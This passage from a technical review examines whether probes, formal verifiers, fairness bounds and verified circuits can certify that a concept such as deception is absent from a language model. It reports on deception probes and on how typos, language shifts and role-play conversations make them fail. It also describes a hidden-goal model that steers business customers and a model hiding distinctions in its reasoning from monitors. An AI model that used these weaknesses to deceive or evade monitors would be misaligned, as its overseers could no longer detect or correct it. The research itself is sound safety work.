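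Balani and Panda attribute the drop to a weaker representation of harmfulness in languages with less training data. But they did not train probes in the other languages, so the information may have been intact along another direction. How well a direction transfers between languages probably also depends on the concept. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained on English transferred to some extent to languages as distant as Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

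Linear representations can change within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B from the activations at the answer to yes/no questions. Such a direction might partly track the answer the model is supposed to give, rather than the true one. To separate the two, they included training data with a prompt announcing that it was opposite day, when the expected answers were the false ones.

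They then gave the model a conversation transcript in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The direction still separated true answers from false ones on general science questions. On questions about the conversation's topic, it inverted, and false answers scored as more factual than true ones. The same happened with a conversation about whether the model is conscious. In a staged argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The effect was much weaker for science-fiction stories and for conversations given to a 4-billion-parameter model.

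The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and that the direction tracks what counts as true within that role. They did not test whether another direction still carried the real answer, but they do conclude that a reading on the factual side does not guarantee reliability. This matters for certificates because, after the chakra conversation, an upper limit on the probe's reading for falsehood would be easier to prove for the false answers than for the true ones.

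### The token at which the probe reads

How easily a probe can read a concept may depend on the token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes probes trained at 20 points along the input to predict whether a model would refuse a request. The signal was weak over most of the input and rose sharply near the end. A proof that bounds a probe's output at an early token could therefore hold for every request, whether or not the model went on to refuse.

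Reading only the last token has the opposite problem. Balani and Panda cite work by Doda (2026) in which evidence relevant to safety appeared at earlier tokens and had faded by the end of the prompt. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) showed in *Latent Undertow* that the last token's activation is also sensitive to trivial changes in nearby text. They trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of the user's message. They then added ordinary typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key in the last word or typing a full stop instead of a question mark, which changed an average of 3.3 characters per message.

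At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 85.4% of malicious prompts, down from 97.4%, so it missed more than five times as many. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The errors moved malicious prompts below the threshold more often than harmless ones above it, and missing a malicious prompt is the worse error when the probe is used to certify absence.

David and colleagues compared this probe with several others. The table shows the change in detection rate in percentage points. In the second test, they put a typo in every other word.

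| Probe | A few errors, mostly near the end | An error in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, average over all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| Highest values over all tokens | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A neural network that read only the last token lost 12.5 points in the first test, slightly more than the linear probe. The extra flexibility did not help, so the weakness came from where the probe was reading. A typing error rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect shrank to less than 15% of that within about ten tokens. Adding a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and training the probe to read at the end of it reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

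The second test shows that reading every token is not enough either. A plain average includes all the damaged tokens, whereas the last two probes can give more weight to tokens that still carry the signal. Stacey and colleagues found a related effect for their correctness probes, but it was clear only when they tested the probes on different tasks. Averaging over the answer's tokens and reading only its last token scored almost the same on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but on different tasks the average scored 0.25 and the last token 0.09.

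### What a fixed network and region settle

A defender of the certificate can reply that much of this evidence is irrelevant, because a verifier works with one set of weights and one input region, and its proof covers every activation the network can produce from that region. Fine-tuning may rotate a direction, but it also changes the weights, and whoever fine-tunes the network can run the verifier again. The proof also does not depend on a test sample, which may be unrepresentative. If the region includes misspelled prompts or prompts in Amharic, the bound holds for those too.

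The reply is correct about the readings. It fully answers the worry that some unfamiliar input in the region will push the reading above the threshold. It also deals with interference that raises the reading, because a sound verifier has to account for every possible combination of features. But interference that lowers the reading makes the bound easier to prove. In the example with three features in two dimensions, the verifier correctly computes a reading of −0.5 for the activation (−0.5, 2.60) and accepts it.

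The proof covers all the activations in the region, but researchers chose the probe's direction and threshold using a separate training set, and the evidence that a low reading means the concept is absent comes from that set. Its activations may come from another language, another token position or the start of a conversation. In the experiments on conversations and languages, the directions stopped tracking what the researchers had fitted them to track, even though the weights were fixed.

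The retraining results suggest fitting the probe on data from the region itself. But a region without the concept contains no examples of it, so the researcher would have to use similar inputs from outside the region, such as other prompts in the same language or other questions at the same point in the same conversation. It is hard to know which inputs are similar enough. After the chakra conversation, the factuality direction still worked on general science questions but had inverted for questions about chakras, so a researcher who checked it only on the science questions would have missed the inversion.

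## What would a stronger certificate of absence have to bound?

Bounding one linear probe's output does not rule out representations of the concept that the probe misses. A stronger certificate could cover more probes, the probe's miss rate, every possible classifier, or the concept's effect on the model's output. The table lists these options roughly in order of strength.

| What the certificate bounds | What it still assumes | Main cost |
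|---|---|---|
| The readings of several probes, or of one nonlinear probe | Every occurrence of the concept triggers at least one of them | Slightly more verification |
| The probe's miss rate as well as its readings | Future inputs resemble the test inputs | Thousands of independent positive examples |
| The accuracy of every possible classifier | The samples represent the population of inputs | A model that discards information |
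| The change in the output when the concept varies | A formal definition of varying the concept | A proof that covers the rest of the network |

### More probes, or a more flexible one

Mahran's join criterion specifies when adding an observer to a group lets the group distinguish more inputs. The group distinguishes two inputs if at least one member does, so a new member helps exactly when it distinguishes a pair that no existing member does. The criterion is named after the operation that combines the members' distinctions. Under this criterion, ten probes that draw the same distinctions can distinguish no more inputs together than one can alone.

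For a certificate, the criterion has to apply to each probe's verdict, meaning whether its reading is above its threshold, because a linear probe's exact reading already differs between almost all prompts. Suppose a verifier proves that no probe's reading ever exceeds its threshold. The concept can then occur only on inputs that all the probes miss, so another probe strengthens the certificate only if it detects an occurrence that the others miss. This condition is stricter than Mahran's, because a probe that adds only false alarms also distinguishes new pairs.

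In the earlier two-neuron network, the probe on h₁ misses the concept wherever x₂ exceeds x₁ by more than 0.5. A second probe that reads h₁ + 0.1h₂, with the same threshold of 0.5, misses exactly the same inputs, because h₁ is 0 there and h₂ is at most 1, so bounding both probes is no better than bounding one. A probe on h₂ would catch every missed input, and a verifier that tried to bound it would return the counterexample (0, 1). Some of the 16 deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues may be redundant in the same way as the first two probes here, since several gave strongly correlated readings.

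One nonlinear probe can replace several linear ones. For example, if the days of the week lie on a circle, a single quadratic probe replaces seven linear probes, one pointing at each day. A small neural network used as a probe is also easy to verify, since it adds only a few layers to a much larger model. But the proof still covers only the classifiers that someone chose, and the premise that they never miss the concept remains unproven.

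### A measured miss rate

Testing can quantify that premise. If a probe's true miss rate is m, the probability that it catches all of n independent positive examples is (1 − m)ⁿ. If it catches them all, the 95% upper limit on m is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is 0.1% for 3,000 examples. One miss would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and ten misses to about 0.57%.

This result is strong for a detector but weak for a small input region. By the formula from the section on correlates, if 1% of all inputs contain the concept, a miss rate of 0.1% rules out nothing in a region covering one input in 100,000. To rule out anything in a region covering one input in a billion, researchers would need to test about 30 million independent positive examples without a miss.

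The examples also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 examples are 100 rewordings each of 30 scenarios, and the probe classifies all rewordings of a scenario the same way. The test then contains only 30 independent results, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%.

Researchers also have to fix the probe and its threshold before the test. If they tried 20 bad probes, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time, assuming independent results. To avoid this, the algorithm in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests only one candidate model on held-out data. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of trying another on the same data.

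The result of even a careful test applies only to inputs like those tested, as with Cheng and colleagues' miss probability for road images. Small differences can matter a lot, as the experiment with typing errors showed. Most positive examples of deception also come from models that researchers instructed or trained to deceive, and nobody knows how closely these examples resemble deception that a model arrives at by itself.

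### A limit on every possible classifier

A certificate could avoid choosing a probe by showing that the activations look almost the same with and without the concept. Let P₁ be the distribution of activations when the concept is present and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. Any classifier, however complicated, amounts to a set A of activations for which it reports the concept. If half of the inputs contain the concept, the classifier's accuracy is

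½P₁(A) + ½(1 − P₀(A)) = ½ + ½(P₁(A) − P₀(A)).

The total variation distance T between the two distributions is the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) over all sets A. No classifier can therefore be more accurate than (1 + T)/2, which is 51% when T is 0.02. A classifier that predicts the concept wherever P₁ has the higher density reaches this limit.

A small T is a much stronger guarantee than linear erasure. In the XOR example, which LEACE leaves unchanged, T is 1 because the two classes never share an activation. If h includes the activations at every token the model's later layers read, the probability of any behaviour they compute from h is at most T higher with the concept than without it.

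However, T describes a whole population, so a small value still allows rare exceptions. With T = 0.02, 2% of the inputs with the concept could have activations that never occur without it, and a classifier could recognise those inputs with no false alarms. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) makes the related point that some decision can be many times more common in one group than in another even if no classifier does much better than chance at telling the groups apart.

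The more serious obstacle is that T is usually 1 in an ordinary language model. By the injectivity theorem, if the prompt determines whether the concept is present, almost no activation can belong to both classes, so a verifier can't prove that T is small. Lowering T would require the model to give some prompts with the concept the same activations as prompts without it, or to add enough noise to make the two classes' activations overlap.

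### How fair representations obtain such a limit

Researchers on algorithmic fairness build systems that bound what any classifier can do with a representation. One party converts people's records into new representations, and other parties train classifiers on them. The first party wants to guarantee that no later classifier can treat two groups, such as men and women, very differently. The usual measure is the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions.

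McNamara and colleagues proved a limit on this gap in a few lines. Let S be 1 or 0 for the two groups, and let D be any decision made from the representation, with 1 as the favourable outcome. Then

P(D = 1 | S = 1) − P(D = 1 | S = 0) = 1 − P(D = 0 | S = 1) − P(D = 1 | S = 0).

The last two terms are D's error rates as a guess about S, so the gap is 1 minus twice their average. The classifier with the smallest average error therefore gives the largest possible gap, which is the total variation distance.

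They also used conditional entropy to derive a limit on the gap. When the groups are equally large, this limit still allows a gap of about 12 percentage points even if the representation carries only 0.01 bits of information about S, so the requirement is demanding.

The best classifier is hard to find. McNamara and colleagues estimated it with a neural network of 100 hidden units and left guarantees from finite samples to future work. Training a network can only show that a certain accuracy is achievable, whereas a certificate has to show that no classifier can do better. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) showed in *Fair Normalizing Flows* how far a trained classifier can fall short of the best one. They used a larger network or a simple preprocessing step to attack representations from three methods that train against one kind of classifier. The table gives accuracy at recovering the protected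 attribute from census records.

| Method | Classifier of the kind used in training | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.0% | 85.2% |
| LAFTR | 72.1% | 84.6% |

The MaxEnt-ARL representation appeared to contain nothing about the attribute, but a slightly different attack recovered it for 85% of people. Similarly, if one nonlinear probe fails to find a concept, that is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, because a different probe might find it.

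Balunović and colleagues' own method makes the best classifier computable. It uses normalizing flows, which are networks that transform one probability distribution into another. Because they are invertible, a standard formula gives the exact density of their outputs from the density of their inputs. The method trains one network for each group to make the two groups' outputs overlap as much as possible. Comparing the two densities at any output gives the best guess about the group, and sampling estimates how often that guess is right. By their formula, measuring T to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 87,000 samples from each group.

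On the census data, the limit on every classifier's accuracy was 61.1%. The best trained attack reached 59.6%, so the limit was tight. The representation remained useful, with 84.4% accuracy on the main task compared with about 86% for the three other methods.

Two restrictions make the method hard to apply to a language model. First, it requires the density of the original inputs for each group, and any error in estimating that density loosens the limit by an amount that researchers usually cannot compute. This may be manageable for census records but is far harder for text. Second, a person's group must be known before the right network can be chosen. An equivalent method for deception would require each input to be labeled as deceptive or not before it was processed, which is what the probe was supposed to determine.

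Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid density estimates by allowing the representation only a small number of values. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The total variation distance is then

T = ½ Σ |P₁(i) − P₀(i)|,

where the sum runs over the cells and each term compares the shares of the two groups that fall in cell i. FARE estimates the composition of the cells from counts of people and adds statistical margins for sampling error. The result holds with 95% confidence for any later classifier, and it requires no assumptions about the shape of the data.

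On a set of health records, one FARE representation had a certified gap of at most 39.1 percentage points, so no classifier could identify the group with more than about 70% balanced accuracy. A classifier that predicted the main outcome with 79.3% accuracy had a measured gap of 26.2 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the certified limit. Some certificates were much tighter, at 12 points, but task accuracy was lower.

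FARE discards detail. Its best accuracy was within 1.5 percentage points of a classifier's accuracy on the original records, a modest loss for predicting a single outcome. One of its fairest representations used only six cells. A language model could not write a useful answer if its later layers received only one of six possible signals. With enough cells to carry the meaning of a prompt, researchers could not collect enough examples in each.

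Luo and colleagues restrict the encoder less and let the user choose both the largest acceptable gap and the confidence level. They train a classifier to recover the group, measure the gap it produces on held-out data, and accept the representation only if a statistical upper limit on the gap is below the chosen value. In repeated experiments on three datasets, the accepted representations met the limit at least 90% of the time, as the chosen confidence level required. The certified limits were also much lower than FARE's, which were often several times the gap the user wanted.

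But their theorem assumes that the trained classifier is the best possible one, when in practice it is only the best that training found. So the certificate is closer to a carefully measured probe result than to a limit on all classifiers. FARE's looser bound is better evidence of absence because a better classifier cannot invalidate it.

### A bound on the concept's effect

The fourth option concerns what the model does instead of what its activations contain. The certificate would prove that

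for all pairs (x, x′) in R, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε,

where f is the model's output, and R is a set of pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. If ε is small, the model makes almost no causal use of the concept on those pairs. No probe is involved, and the proof covers every path from the concept to the output, including paths that nobody has found.

For some concepts, R is easy to define. Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal model steered customers towards a fictional company only when the prompt marked them as business customers. R could contain every pair of prompts in some region that differ only in that mark. If the output hardly changed within every pair, the model could not be treating the two kinds of customer very differently on those prompts. For the actual model, a verifier with enough time would return a pair on which the answers differed.

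The method is much harder to apply to deception, because matched pairs are hard to write and the output could change for other reasons. An honest and a deceptive answer to the same question are also different outputs by definition, so requiring them to match makes no sense. The method suits concepts that should make no difference to the answer, such as the customer's type or whether the model is being tested.

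#### Verified circuits

Work on verified circuits supplies some of the tools for these proofs. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that reproduces a given behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a circuit and the full network side by side in one larger network, then use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs over a continuous region. The same construction could compare two copies of a model whose inputs differ only in the concept.

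Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on standard image classifiers from the verification literature. The usual way to find a circuit is to remove components one by one for as long as the output stays close to the original on sampled inputs. They compared this with a version that removes a component only if a verifier proves that the output stays close throughout the region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the whole region | Time per sampled circuit | Time per proven circuit |
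|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

Sampling missed failures in more than half of the sampled circuits on every dataset. The proven circuits all held over the whole region, as the proofs guarantee, and were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 components on CIFAR-10 compared with 16.5 for the sampled circuits. However, a proof took thousands of times longer than sampling.

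In another experiment, Hadad and colleagues let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on inputs in a region, and proved that the output still barely changed. This is close to a proof of causal absence. If the concept varies within that region and only affects components outside the circuit, the model barely uses it on the tested inputs. A full proof would also have to show that the components inside the circuit do not carry the concept, which is the original problem for a smaller network.

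Proofs for language models have so far required tiny or modified models. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, first verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The circuits select the correct closing quotation mark in one task and the correct closing bracket in another. Each task has 128 possible inputs.

Somani then searched for small circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, but found no exact ones. A bracket circuit that was correct on all 256 prompts used to find it was correct on 247 of 256 new prompts. Another search with more data produced a circuit that was correct on 255 of 256. The circuit that finally got every new prompt right used all 144 heads.

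For the quotation-mark task, Somani removed the model's normalization steps, replaced attention heads with short symbolic programs, and adjusted only the weights that connect those programs to the rest of the model. A verifier proved in 67 seconds that the resulting three-connection circuit chooses the right quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and that the choice does not depend on the text between the marks. This invariance has the same form as the condition on R above, with the quoted text in place of the concept.

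The proof also holds if the final activation changes slightly. Let u₁ and u₂ be the weight vectors that turn the final activation into scores for the two quotation marks. If no coordinate of the activation changes by more than ε, the difference between the scores changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of u₁ − u₂. The choice between the marks stays the same as long as this product is smaller than the original difference. The limit this puts on ε was 0.015 on the prompt where it was smallest, and the median was 0.023. A certificate for a concept could use the same calculation, by proving that varying the concept never moves any coordinate by more than this limit.

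Somani found that the model had other ways to choose the quotation mark. When he removed the two heads that the programs would later replace, the model still got 1,256 of 1,280 choices right. So even if a proof shows that one circuit does not use a concept, other parts of the model may use it. Somani says that his proof covers only the modified model and the listed prompts, and that running all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check the choices themselves.

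#### Certified replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff worked with less heavily modified models, but they proved a different property. They studied two kinds of network that make activations easier to read: sparse autoencoders, which rebuild the residual stream from a small number of active features, and transcoders, which use such features to imitate a multi-layer perceptron. Researchers label the features by looking at the inputs that activate them.

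These networks could in principle support a stronger certificate than a probe, because they account for the whole activation. Suppose a verifier proves that no coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than δ, and that every feature related to the concept stays inactive. Anything left of the concept must then be in the remaining features or in the reconstruction error. Ruling out the remaining features again requires trusting their labels. How much the error could hold depends on δ, and small errors in each coordinate can add up. In GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, an error of 1 in each gives an error vector of length about 28.

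For the sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's first layer, the certified error was less than 1 when synonyms replaced the words of a sentence. This was about as large as the change the synonyms caused in the model's activations. The certified error grew in later layers, and attacks found larger actual errors there too, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 to reduce the certified error cut it by about 90%.

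The features were much less stable. Even after retraining, the verifier could prove for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20 under rewording. In one example, a sentence about cultivating a pathogen activated features for that meaning of "culture", but replacing words with synonyms made features for workplace culture dominant. A certificate based on the pathogen features would have missed the reworded request. Part of the instability comes from the model, since replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction 21% of the time.

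Ladner and Althoff also verified replacement networks for models with one to two billion parameters, so joining the layers is now a bigger obstacle than the size of an individual layer. A proof for the whole model requires every possible output of one block to fall inside the region verified for the next. For the layer-6 autoencoder in GPT-2, the verified region was still about five times too small.

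### What to rely on in the meantime

None of these certificates is available for a concept like deception in a deployed model, so researchers disagree about how much to expect from interpretability. In a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that interpretability is unlikely to provide highly reliable safeguards and that people should treat it as one layer of defence among several.

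How much several imperfect monitors catch together depends on whether they miss the same cases. If three monitors each miss 10% of cases, only 0.1% escape all three when the misses are independent, but 10% escape when the monitors all miss the same cases. Mahran's results support combining different kinds of monitor for this reason. Suppose a model can make one channel, such as its written reasoning, show anything. If an evaluator checks that all the channels are consistent, the model can use that channel to hide only the distinctions that every other channel misses. Adding an activation probe to a text monitor can therefore reduce what the model can hide, even if neither could certify absence alone.

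The argument for seeking proofs is that more testing cannot always make up for a missing guarantee. Mahran shows that no behavioural test can distinguish a weaker model from a stronger one that imitates it exactly, so a claim that a model lacks an ability has to assume that it is not imitating a weaker one. Jovanović and colleagues argue that testing a few classifiers is not enough, because people who release a representation cannot control which classifiers others train on it. In interpretability, Hadad and colleagues found that most of the circuits that passed sampled tests failed somewhere in the region.

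For today's models, the case for several imperfect layers of monitoring seems stronger. Probes can already catch a large share of known kinds of deception, while the best proof for a model of GPT-2's size concerns quotation marks. Faster verifiers alone probably won't produce certificates of absence, because a useful limit on how well any classifier can detect a concept is usually false for an ordinary language model, and no verifier can prove a false statement. FARE obtained its guarantee by restricting what the representation could contain, and Somani obtained his by rebuilding part of the model. Ladner and Althoff likewise suggest designing language models with verification in mind.
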